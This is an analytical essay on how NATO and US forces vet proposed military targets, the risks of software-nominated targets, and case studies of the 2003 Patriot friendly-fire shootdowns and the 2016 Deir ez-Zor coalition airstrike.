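# Target vetting in coalition warfare and the errors of automated targeting

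## How allied forces check a proposed target

Military targeting is choosing what to attack and matching a weapon, or another method, to each choice. Allied forces divide this work. One country's drone may find a building, another country's analysts may study the pictures, a multinational headquarters may add the building to a target list, and a third country's aircraft may bomb it. Several checks take place between the finding and the bombing, and one of their main purposes is to prevent misidentification, which is mistaking a civilian, protected or friendly person or object for an enemy target.

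Software now finds some potential targets. NATO has bought one such system, the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built for the US military. Autonomous reconnaissance uses drones, satellites or other sensing systems whose software detects and classifies objects and proposes them as targets without a person watching the feed. An automated nomination is a target that software has proposed and nobody has yet reviewed.

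According to the written procedures, intelligence staff check the evidence for a proposed target, operations staff and lawyers check the strike's purpose and legality, and a commander decides whether to go ahead. An ally can keep its own forces out of a strike but usually can't stop another country's. Several of the checks are easier to shorten or skip than they appear in a diagram of the process.

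Three documents contain most of the detail. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) covers operations that the alliance runs. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the other two, *Joint Publication 3-60*, which is the general doctrine, and *Target Development Standards* (2016), an instruction with the rules for vetting. The NATO edition was still current in February 2026, according to the British government's page for *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting (AJP-3.9)*. Both American texts have newer editions, from 2024 for the doctrine and 2018 for the instruction. This section describes the older editions, so details such as deadlines may have changed.

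American officers in a coalition work under both national and multinational doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders in a multinational force to follow the multinational doctrine that the United States has ratified. But the United States recorded ten reservations to NATO's 2021 text, and one of them directs US personnel to follow national doctrine wherever the two differ.

### Vetting, validation and approval

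In a hypothetical case, a drone over a contested district photographs a long, low building with earth banks on two sides and trucks backing up to it. The drone's software labels the building an ammunition store and sends the label and coordinates to a headquarters.

In vetting, intelligence staff check that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, for example that a site is an ammunition store and that the enemy uses it. NATO calls its version quality control and defines it as an activity, led by intelligence staff, that "assesses the accuracy of the supporting targeting intelligence" and informs the people who validate the target.

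Operations staff lead validation, the decision that a target fits the commander's objectives, international law and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how a force may use its weapons), and may go on a target list. Approval is the decision to strike the target now, and a commander needs what NATO calls target engagement authority to give it.

A target can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose analysts correctly identify a building as an ammunition store, but the commander needs the road beside it intact for next week's advance and no available weapon would spare the road. The target passes vetting but fails validation. Now suppose the building is a seed merchant's warehouse wrongly labelled as an ammunition store. NATO counts ammunition depots among the things that will almost always be military targets, and "military supply and storage" is one of its sample categories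 of target, so a lawyer and an operations officer relying on the label would have no reason to object. An analyst has to catch the error. Finally, suppose the building is an ammunition store and already on a target list, but a column of refugees has halted next to it on the morning of the strike. The commander should refuse the strike, even though vetting and validation were both sound.

When a classifier nominates targets, the error to expect is a wrong label, as with the seed warehouse, and legal review is poorly suited to catching it.

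NATO's definition of validation overlaps slightly with vetting because it also covers the accuracy and credibility of the sources. In principle, then, the validators recheck the intelligence. In practice, the intelligence staff give them an overview of it, which is closer to presenting the same evidence again than to an independent check.

### From a detection to a candidate target

NATO divides the work into a cycle of six phases, the first of which happens before the drone takes off. In phase 1, the commander of the joint task force, the headquarters that runs the operation, sets objectives and targeting guidance. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political decision-making body, approves the broad sets of targets the force may attack and how much collateral damage it may cause. An annex to the operation plan records who may approve which strikes and what counts as sufficient identification.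 If the Council hasn't approved military supply and storage as a target set, the commander must get permission from a higher authority before anyone can attack the store.

The drone's nomination enters in phase 2, target development, at a step NATO calls target discovery, which means locating and identifying objects of interest. Analysts then begin basic target development, for which the alliance sets five standards: identification, location, function, significance and description. The software in the example has supplied a location and a tentative function. Analysts still have to establish which building this is in the alliance's records, what it does for the enemy, and how much its loss would hurt the enemy.

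This phase also includes quality control, which intelligence staff coordinate at least one command level above the joint task force. This keeps the people who check the file somewhat separate from those who built it. The staff also bring in specialists from the wider intelligence community. The seed warehouse in the example is most likely to be recognized as civilian at this stage. An imagery analyst might notice that the earth banks are silage clamps, or a signals analyst might report that no military radio has ever transmitted from the site.

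The people who review a proposed target may all rely on the same source. NATO keeps an integrated database of every entity in its area of interest, including possible targets and protected sites, and derives it mainly from an American database. Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), the alliance's top military headquarters, maintains the NATO database and is supposed to keep it under constant review. Staff also draw the first version of the no-strike list from it. If someone entered a clinic as a storehouse years ago, the target developer, the quality controller and the officer who consults the no-strike list can each look the building up and get the same wrong answer. Adding reviewers does little to correct this kind of shared-source error, because they rely on the same faulty data, but a new photograph or a call to someone who has been there might help a lot.

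The building goes on the candidate target list once its file meets the standards for quality control and for a further round of analysis. That analysis covers how the enemy system would react to losing the target.

### Validation and the lists

A Target Validation Board then takes up the candidate. The commander of the joint task force chairs the board or delegates the chair, and operations, intelligence and legal staff support it. The result is a place on a list, or removal from consideration. The lists have similar names and very different consequences:

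| List | What is on it |
| --- | --- |
| Candidate target list | Proposed targets still in development, before validation |
| Joint target list | Validated targets that await selection for attack |
| Restricted target list | Valid targets with a limit on when, how or whether to strike them |
| No-strike list | Objects and entities that law or policy protects from attack |
| Target nomination list | Targets that a nation or component command puts forward for attack |
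| Joint prioritized target list | Targets that the commander has approved, with the force of an order to engage them |
| Prioritized target list | One component command's share of the joint prioritized list |

(A component command is the air, land, sea or special operations part of the force. It may well receive targets that another component nominated, so the people who strike the store may never have handled the evidence for it.)

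The no-strike list protects a site only if someone has entered it with the right coordinates and description. Allies can also disagree about what protection means. Under NATO's rules, a force may attack a listed entity only if intelligence shows that the enemy is using it in a way that conflicts with its protected function and that this function has stopped. A church that the enemy uses solely to store weapons can become a target, but a hospital that houses a command post and still treats patients stays protected. The United States rejected that passage in its reservations, arguing that an object is either a military objective or it isn't, and that military use removes the protection even if civilian use continues. Two allies reading the same accurate file can therefore disagree about whether they may attack a working hospital with suspected ammunition in its basement.

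Allies can also disagree about how to treat doubt. NATO's text contains a presumption that, in case of doubt, an object normally devoted to civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. In 2021 the United States rejected this too, holding that customary international law contains no such presumption. The disagreement may matter a good deal when software has labelled a warehouse a probable ammunition store. International law separately requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target.

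### Estimating the damage and confirming the target

In phase 3, staff work out how to attack the store and what else the attack would hit. They produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the unintended deaths and damage. NATO has no method of its own and uses the American one. Certified analysts look at the target's location and its distance from non-military buildings, then vary the weapon, the method of attack and the time of day to reduce the risk. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require American analysts to identify the nearest civilian object inside a set radius by its function, distance and direction. NATO also depends on its members to choose weapons and measure exact target coordinates.

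The collateral damage estimate assumes that the target has been correctly identified and predicts who else a strike would hurt. If analysts have mistaken a seed warehouse for a purely military site, they will count the houses across the road but have no reason to count the warehouse staff. A low estimate can therefore make a strike look safe, but it is not evidence that the identification is right.

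In phase 4, the commander of the joint task force approves the prioritized list. NATO's text states explicitly that the estimate aids the commander's judgment of what is proportionate but doesn't replace it. The commander may delegate engagement authority within limits on the type of target and the expected collateral damage, and must pass the decision up if a strike would exceed those limits. In close air support, where aircraft help troops in contact with the enemy, the authority to clear weapons release can be delegated to the controller who talks to the pilot.

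Before the strike in phase 5, the force needs positive identification, which means reasonable certainty, from observation and analysis, that the object at a location is a valid military objective. NATO splits this into function and location, and staff are far better equipped to establish location. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have American staff record aimpoints to a thousandth of a second of arc, about three centimetres on the ground, and state the error at 90 percent assurance. They ask for no such figure on function, such as how certain staff are that a building holds ammunition.

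NATO's definition lists several ways to identify a target, including visual recognition, electronic sensors and systems that tell friend from foe. It doesn't specify whether a person has to do the recognising, which could become a problem with autonomous reconnaissance. If the drone that nominated a building as an ammunition store flies past again an hour before the strike and its software returns the same label, hurried staff may record a confirmation when the software has only repeated its original guess. A different sensor would be a better check, as would a person looking at the raw pictures with the possibility in mind that the building is a warehouse.

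Those who carry out the strike must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the collateral damage would be excessive. Phase 6, assessment, takes place after the strike, so it can't protect the people in the building, but it can correct the records. NATO also includes a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties in this phase. However, assessors mainly examine whether the strike had its intended effect, and they may miss a misidentified target because a destroyed seed warehouse looks much like a destroyed ammunition store.

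### What an ally can refuse

The 2021 edition of the doctrine changed the vocabulary of national control. In their summary of changes, NATO's drafters reported that they had removed references to "vetting", which they called a national responsibility. They also dropped "red card holder", the usual name for a national officer in a coalition headquarters who can refuse the use of that nation's forces or bases for a strike. (One "vetted" slipped through, in the passage on target lists.)

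The text still provides for an officer with the power to refuse, now called a "national approval authority", who can invoke the nation's caveats and veto its participation in particular strikes. The officer works within limits set at home and refers anything beyond them to the capital. National approval is separate from NATO's engagement authority, so a strike with an ally's aircraft can need two approvals, one from the NATO commander and one from the aircraft's own government. If that government refuses, the commander can look for another country's aircraft.

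After the change to vetting, NATO still runs its own quality control, and nations may run theirs before they nominate a target. But the doctrine sets no common standard for what a nation's vetting has to include. A headquarters that receives a nomination from an ally may therefore know that the ally checked the target but know little about how.

The alliance has a formal procedure, sensitive target approval and review, for targets where the planned action needs review at the strategic or national level. The Council can name such targets at the outset, and the task force commander typically lacks the authority to approve them. Once validated, they go on the restricted list. SHAPE staff then take the case to a Target Clearance Board, through which the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, NATO's top operational commander, can approve the strike, reject it or send it up to the Council. The Council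 decides by consensus, so at that level a single member can block a target for everyone.

Nations may also run their own reviews of targets that they consider sensitive, even if NATO doesn't consider them sensitive. NATO asks nations to declare these categories of target well in advance, because the targeting cycle has to allow time for reviews in national capitals. NATO also expects to have consent for targeting from the country where the operation takes place.

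These checks depend on the ally knowing about the target. National representatives should have access to the proposed lists at the level where they serve. Partner countries outside NATO are in a weaker position, since target material is routinely classified NATO SECRET and SHAPE has to work out what they may see. Every review described here concerns whether a country is willing to take part. If a building is wrongly labelled an "ammunition store" and its target folder shows no problems, a national officer can still refuse the target for political or legal reasons, but will catch the error only if the nation has its own intelligence on the building.

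### The American vetting vote

The United States kept the word vetting and spelled out the procedure in far more detail than NATO has. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 instruction, any combatant command, service or agency can nominate something for development as a target. An independent reviewer first checks that the file meets the required standard for completeness and documentation, and returns it with comments if it doesn't. The Americans call this step quality control, a phrase NATO uses for a check of the intelligence.

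The command then sends a vetting request to four agencies: the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (satellite imagery and maps) and the National Security Agency (intercepted communications). It can invite others but doesn't need their votes. If the target lies in another command's area, that command votes as well.

The agencies go through nine elements of the file. These include the target's name, location, function and description, its significance within the enemy's system, the expected effect of striking it, and the sources. Each agency judges the accuracy of the file within its own discipline, and leaves aside whether a strike would be a good idea. It has four possible votes:

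- **Concur.** The agency agrees with the description of the target.
- **Concur with comments.** It agrees, but has found minor errors or has something to add.
- **Nonconcur.** It disagrees, and must give its reasons.
- **Abstain.** It lacks the expertise or the intelligence to judge, and must state this.

If an agency misses the deadline, the command may not record the missing response as an abstention. It must document its attempts to get an answer, note that none came, and tell the commander or whoever validates the target that the agency did not respond.

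This system works well for making disagreement visible, but the vetting rules don't give a nonconcur the force of a veto. It goes into the target's record for the validating officer to weigh. Abstentions could matter even more for automated nominations. If the only source on a building is one drone, an agency that works from intercepts or informants would properly abstain. The building might then go forward on one or two concurring votes, possibly from analysts who looked at the same pictures.

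Commanders may forgo vetting, although the Joint Chiefs warn that this is "not recommended" and may significantly increase the operational risk. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016), a notice for the Federation of American Scientists, highlights a related warning, which the Pentagon printed in bold, that careless target development can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

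Time and staff limit vetting in practice. The intelligence agencies normally have ten working days to answer. In an expedited case they have at most 48 hours, and the command must justify the hurry with something more specific than "operational necessity". The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the agencies have a limited capacity to vet, so a batch should contain about 20 targets, and a command must justify a larger one.

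Information about a vetted target can also become outdated. The instruction calls for a new vote only if someone has observed a significant change in what the target does, so a change can be missed if no one is still watching. To limit this risk, each command sets a maximum age for the supporting intelligence, and a target that has passed the limit and come off the list should be vetted and validated again before it returns. In long-term planning, though, the standard interval for rechecking target graphics, the annotated images in a file, is five years, in which time a warehouse can change hands several times. In a crisis, staff are supposed to recheck the relevant graphics as quickly as possible before operations begin.

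### When there is less than a day

The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which covers known targets that staff develop, check and list in advance. Dynamic targeting covers targets that they find or select too late for that process, usually within the current 24-hour period. Even an expedited American vetting request takes 48 hours, although a command may ask the agencies to answer faster.

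If the trucks at the suspected store are loading and will be gone by evening, staff use NATO's sequence for dynamic targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. The software nominates the target at "find", where staff decide whether the detection deserves attention. To "fix" the target, they point other sensors at it, establish its coordinates and make a first assessment of risk. While they "track" it, they maintain positive identification and watch for civilians' everyday movements. In the "target" step, they apply the collateral damage restrictions and the rules of engagement, and seek final approval.

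NATO still expects staff to complete development and validation for a target that nobody anticipated. But the seven steps include no quality control and no check by a higher headquarters that the intelligence is right. In effect, positive identification also has to serve as vetting, within hours or minutes and often using the same sensors that produced the nomination.

The pressure is greatest with time-sensitive targets, which the commander has designated in advance as warranting immediate attack. Staff prepare a matrix showing, for each type of target, who may approve the strike, how much collateral damage is acceptable and how much identification the commander wants. In NATO's sample matrix, a loaded missile launcher within range of allied forces is to be engaged immediately with any available asset. The commander may accept more risk for such a target, within the law. Identification requirements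 can also be strict and may call for data from several sensors, particularly in a town.

The checking still needed depends largely on whether the software has found a new target or one already on file. Some targets in the deliberate process are "on call", meaning that staff have developed and validated them, planned the attack, and are waiting for them to appear. If the drone's software reports one of these, people have already examined the intelligence on what it is, but they still need to confirm that this is the same object. Nobody has examined the intelligence in advance for a building that is first recorded at noon and may be under attack by three.

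## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: approval without vetting

Air defence crews have less time to decide than even the most hurried strike planners. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using the Patriot missile system shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In both cases, Patriot's software had reported an incoming enemy missile. Soldiers approved the launch or set it off, but the official findings contain no account of anyone checking the software's classification against a source outside the Patriot system.

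Operators can approve a machine's output, meaning they agree to act on it, without checking it against information that the machine didn't supply, such as a flight plan, a call to an air traffic controller or a different kind of sensor. Only such a check resembles vetting. The Patriot cases are a useful baseline for judging newer targeting software because the crews had so little to check with.

### How Patriot classified a track

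A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station, where the crew watches tracks (the moving objects the radar is following). Its job in Iraq was to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. But it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

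The radar measures where an object is and how it moves, and the software infers what the object is. Patriot's software compared each track's flight profile (its speed, altitude and path) with stored criteria for different threats. It also used identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Patriot's criteria counted a missing reply towards a hostile classification, although an ally with a broken transponder would fail to reply just as an enemy missile would. The crew saw the classification as a symbol on the radar display.

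*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes Patriot's two launch modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles, and it gave operators few chances to intervene. The Army initially told crews not to use it. After crews fired at Iraqi Scud missiles in automatic mode in 1991, the Army came to rely on it, and by 2002 its guidance made automatic engagement the default. Hawley, a psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, wrote a paper in 1992 urging caution, but it had little effect.

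### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in Britain), when it had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

The fullest official account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their system displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery interrogated the track by IFF and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also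 found that the crew had followed the rules, and that it found no negligence.

The British board of inquiry thought the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles were far too broad. They covered the many such missiles available worldwide, when they could have been limited to the known threat from Iraq, and a Tornado descending towards its own airfield fitted them. The board also found that the rules of engagement weren't robust enough to stop a launch once the software had misclassified the aircraft.

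A working transponder would have prevented the classification. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF, known as Mode 4, before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. It suspected a power failure that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The crew could use the procedures for flying home with a failed IFF only if they knew it had failed.

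The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted system that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a complete power failure in the Tornado's IFF would presumably have disabled Mode 1 too.

The missing communications equipment probably mattered more. It was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown a pair of aircraft returning home. The board judged that a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft without a working IFF.

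The crew had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and gave little attention to recognizing false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted each target checked again before a launch. Batteries kept their software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This added a human step but gave that person no new information about the target.

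On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30, was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when Patriot missiles shot him down near Karbala, in central Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that he had described avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns in his last e-mail home.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings. One battery reported a missile to a command centre, which also classified the track as one. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also identified a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary didn't explain how the operators had mistaken an aircraft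 for a much faster missile, and the Post gives no figure for how long they had to decide.

Hawley describes the last step differently. In his account, the tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. The director didn't know, or forgot under pressure, that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

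Hawley also attributes the original track to electromagnetic interference and writes that there was no ballistic missile. The interceptor searched for one with its own seeker and found White's aircraft. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars close to one another could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. If the two radars created the false track together in this case, it was a shared-source error, and the second battery's report was weak confirmation. An IFF interrogation of the false track might not have helped, because no aircraft was on that path to reply.

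Investigators disagreed about how much blame the operators deserved. The inquiry found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but Central Command decided against disciplinary action. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that there was enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight and thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

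### How often the check failed

Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the war, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, so about 18 percent of its eleven engagements were against the wrong target. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged, and the two losses amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties. With so few enemy missiles and so many friendly aircraft, a very low error rate per flight could still produce a high proportion of bad engagements.

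These figures aren't enough to calculate a catch rate, the share of wrong classifications that the crews stopped, because neither the British summary nor the Defense Science Board summary gives the number of false alarms the crews recognized and ignored. Ding notes that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft often enough to frighten pilots. On 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery and destroyed it, without casualties.

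Some of the faults were well known before the war. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Operational testing had also shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. According to Ding, the problem remained uncorrected and operators' training didn't cover it.

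### Automation bias or missing information

A common explanation for the shootdowns is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that operators had the final say in both cases but trusted incorrect signals from their radar systems. It cites Army researchers who found a culture of "trusting the system without question". CSET similarly blames the Army's preference for automatic mode, its rote training and Patriot's reputation from 1991.

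Ding puts more weight on the system's design. He doubts that even experienced operators could have done much better, because they had very little time or information with which to override the software. McCarthy's MIT thesis on the Tornado, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), uses a method that establishes what information each decision-maker had and lacked before attributing an accident to human error.

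To compare the explanations, suppose first that a more sceptical crew had faced the same display on the night the Tornado was lost. The flight profile met the criteria and there was no IFF response, so they would have had no specific evidence that the track was friendly. They could still have waited, which would probably have saved the aircraft, but they would have been risking their own lives on a general suspicion of false alarms, and nobody had trained them to judge how common those were. Now suppose that the original crew, still trusting the system, had been connected to the wider air picture. The British board thought they would then have been more likely to identify the Tornado correctly.

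Missing information therefore seems to me a misleadingly modest phrase for the main problem in the Tornado case.

The crew had almost no way to find out that the software was wrong. Automation bias, which laboratory experiments suggest is real, may help explain why they didn't wait, but the British findings don't describe any contrary evidence that the crew ignored.

Automation bias is more plausible in the F/A-18 case because more people were involved, they could talk to each other, and the Tornado's loss ten days earlier had shown that the software made mistakes. But much of their confidence came from other operators' reports. If Hawley's account is right, the tactical director never decided to fire, and the fatal mistake was misunderstanding what the system would do next.

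The explanation affects the remedy, because warning operators about automation bias may make them hesitate but won't tell them which tracks are friendly. Giving people more control also has limits. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after reporting that it was descending. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown it climbing, but Ding notes that the display had no indicator for the rate of change in altitude, so operators had to work it out themselves.

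### How air defence differs from a planned strike

A Patriot crew that waits too long may die, and so may the troops it is protecting, whereas staff considering a strike on a suspected ammunition store can usually wait another day. Lack of time partly excuses the Patriot crews, but it is therefore a much weaker excuse in deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting falls in between, depending on whether the target is about to attack or only about to leave.

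A well-connected air defence crew can also often confirm within seconds that an aircraft is friendly, because friendly aircraft carry transponders, follow published routes and appear in flight plans. Strike planners have no comparable way to confirm that a building such as a seed warehouse is civilian.

Mistakes are also easier to discover in air defence. The Royal Air Force knew it had lost a Tornado, and British investigators had the wreckage, the flight data recorder and witness statements from both countries. A force that bombs a misidentified building may have no access to the site and no missing crew to prompt an inquiry.

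### What changed afterwards

The most drastic change came immediately after the loss of the F/A-18, when the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific authorization from its own controllers outside the battery. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to request authorization, so the change effectively took Patriot out of the war. Hawley writes that, luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down. The Air Force still held engagement authority when he was writing in 2017.

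The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, repairing Mode 4 and improving the links between air defence systems. In December 2004, the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* listed software that classified objects better and satellite radios that connected battalions to higher headquarters. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry called for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and for a cockpit warning that covered every kind of IFF failure.

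The Army also began using incidents like those of 2003 to teach operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley welcomed this, but found that training was not much longer than before and that crews still moved on before they became proficient. Similar errors continued in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

Other air defence crews have since shot down friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The ship's crew had not taken part in planning that night's strikes, and its watch team didn't understand when the aircraft would return, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that a radar plane overhead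 was also having problems, which removed another source of independent confirmation.

In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. The announcement gave no cause. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports the Iranian pilots' claim that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible, so there is no good basis for blaming Patriot.

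## Two coalition airstrikes in Iraq and Syria that passed review

The US-led coalition that fought the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria usually had hours or days to examine a target, while a Patriot crew had about a minute. Officers from many countries worked at the Combined Air Operations Center (CAOC), the headquarters in Qatar that ran the air war. People, not software, proposed the targets. These conditions made errors much easier to catch, but at least two disastrous strikes still passed the coalition's reviews.

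In September 2016, near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria, coalition aircraft bombed fighters aligned with the Syrian government because analysts had mistaken them for Islamic State. In June 2015, at Hawija in northern Iraq, Dutch F-16s bombed a car-bomb factory that intelligence staff had correctly identified. The explosives inside blew up and killed at least 70 civilians. A better check of the target's identity could have prevented the Deir ez-Zor strike but not the one at Hawija.

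### One vehicle and a camp

Most of what the public knows about the Deir ez-Zor strike comes from Brigadier General Richard Coe, who investigated it for US Air Forces Central Command. Pellerin's *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation* reports that his team interviewed more than 70 people and studied over 250 pages of written testimony. SBS's *Australian bombs hit wrong targets in Syria* reports that one of the team's four members was Australian. Coe had spent the previous year deployed in the same campaign with authority to approve strikes, so he knew the process well but was also judging people who did a job he had recently held.

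The error began with a vehicle that a surveillance aircraft followed for hours. Planners decided early on, from its occupants' behavior, that it belonged to the Islamic State, according to Air Force Times' *Investigation confirmation bias mistakes led coalition to mistakenly bomb Syrian troops* (2016). The vehicle then drove to a camp with tents, tunnels and fighting positions. People there treated it "with deference", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken Targeting, Communication Delays Caused Strike on Syrian Forces*, and analysts concluded that the whole camp was Islamic State.

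Accounts differ on how long the coalition watched the target. Oakford (2016), writing for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, says drone surveillance began on 16 September, the day before the strike. Stars and Stripes reports about two days of monitoring.

The attack began at 1:55 p.m. on 17 September. American, British, Danish and Australian aircraft dropped 34 guided weapons and fired 380 cannon rounds. Coe's team couldn't visit the site and confirmed 15 deaths from overhead video, but believed the true number was much higher. Russia put the number at 62, and press reports of the count by the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, range from 80 to 90. The names of the dead do little to settle the number, since Oakford reports that all twelve senior officers whom pro-government media listed as killed had appeared in earlier reports of deaths.

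### Why further surveillance confirmed the error

After analysts labelled the vehicle, most of what they saw was ambiguous. The men at the camp had military weapons and vehicles but no recognizable uniforms, and the analysts saw no flags or unit markings. Coe said that in many ways the men "looked and acted like" the fighters the coalition had been attacking for two years. Vice Admiral David Johnston, head of Australia's joint operations, gave the same explanation in The New Daily's *Australian bombs hit wrong targets in Syria* (2016).

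But irregular forces on the government's side could also be armed and out of uniform. An observation helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. The coalition knew that both Islamic State fighters and government troops operated in the area, so seeing armed men without uniforms wasn't strong evidence for either. The analysts could become more confident after hours of similar pictures without gaining much more evidence.

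The friendly reception at the camp was even less useful for checking the original label. It was good evidence that the people in the vehicle and the people in the camp were on the same side, but not evidence of whether that side was the Islamic State or government forces. The analysts treated the vehicle's identity as settled and extended it to everyone who was friendly towards it. They could instead have treated anything at the camp that looked like a regular army as a reason to doubt that identification.

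CENTCOM's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016) attributes the mistake to "confirmation bias", "improper labeling" and "invalid assumptions". Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and accept information that fits one's existing beliefs. Coe also spoke of "group think", according to Dawn's *Big blunders behind botched US-led strike in Syria in September*. The coalition had rarely operated around Deir ez-Zor, and its staff didn't know the terrain well, which made these problems worse.

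These explanations are plausible, but they can overstate the role of psychology in the failure. Even an unbiased analyst would have had trouble correcting the label from that video alone. Other people had the useful evidence but couldn't get it to the people making the decision.

### Where the doubts stopped

An intelligence analyst watching the video remotely saw a tank and typed into a chat room, "What we're looking at can't possibly be ISIL." The analyst had never seen the Islamic State use one. Others at the CAOC had recently seen Islamic State fighters seize a tank from the Syrian army in the same general area, so they had an explanation for this one. Coe thought the explanation was "not unreasonable at the time".

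I think that's fair, but it only shows that the tank could have belonged to the Islamic State. The Syrian army was fighting in the area, so the question was whether the tank was more likely to be captured or still the army's. The people who approved the strike couldn't consider this because nobody passed the warning on to them.

Shortly before the attack, someone called out a possible flag in the target area. The camp had been identified as Islamic State partly because it had no flags, so the call should have led people to reconsider. But according to the redacted investigation summary that Oakford quotes, the call "went unacknowledged" because of "task saturation and target fixation", meaning that people were too busy and too focused on a target they had already identified.

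Consortium News' *The ‘Mistaken’ US Airstrike on Syrian Troops* (2016) reports that an intelligence agency had prepared a second map, available at the CAOC, that contradicted the one supporting the strike. The officials involved in the targeting decisions denied knowing about it. Consortium News argues that the strike was deliberate, which Coe's investigation rejected. I think the map is better evidence of poor information sharing. The coalition had told Russia, Syria's ally, that the strike was coming, and stopped the attack as soon as it understood the Russian warning. Neither action fits well with a plan to attack Syrian troops.

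The procedure made it easier to miss these signs. Planners began preparing a deliberate strike, then shifted towards dynamic targeting after they saw the vehicle's occupants meet other groups. Coe called the result a "hybrid". It lacked the outside scrutiny of the deliberate process. In dynamic targeting, staff are supposed to make up for the shorter review by considering alternative interpretations as events unfold, but according to Coe, mixing the two processes allowed the planners "to not fully and critically second-guess their conclusions".

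According to the redacted summary, it was also unclear who had the authority to choose between developing the target further and striking it that day. There was no "red team", a group of analysts whose job is to argue against the prevailing interpretation, and Coe recommended using one. The analyst in the chat room had done a red team's work without its formal standing, so colleagues could treat the objection as an ordinary message.

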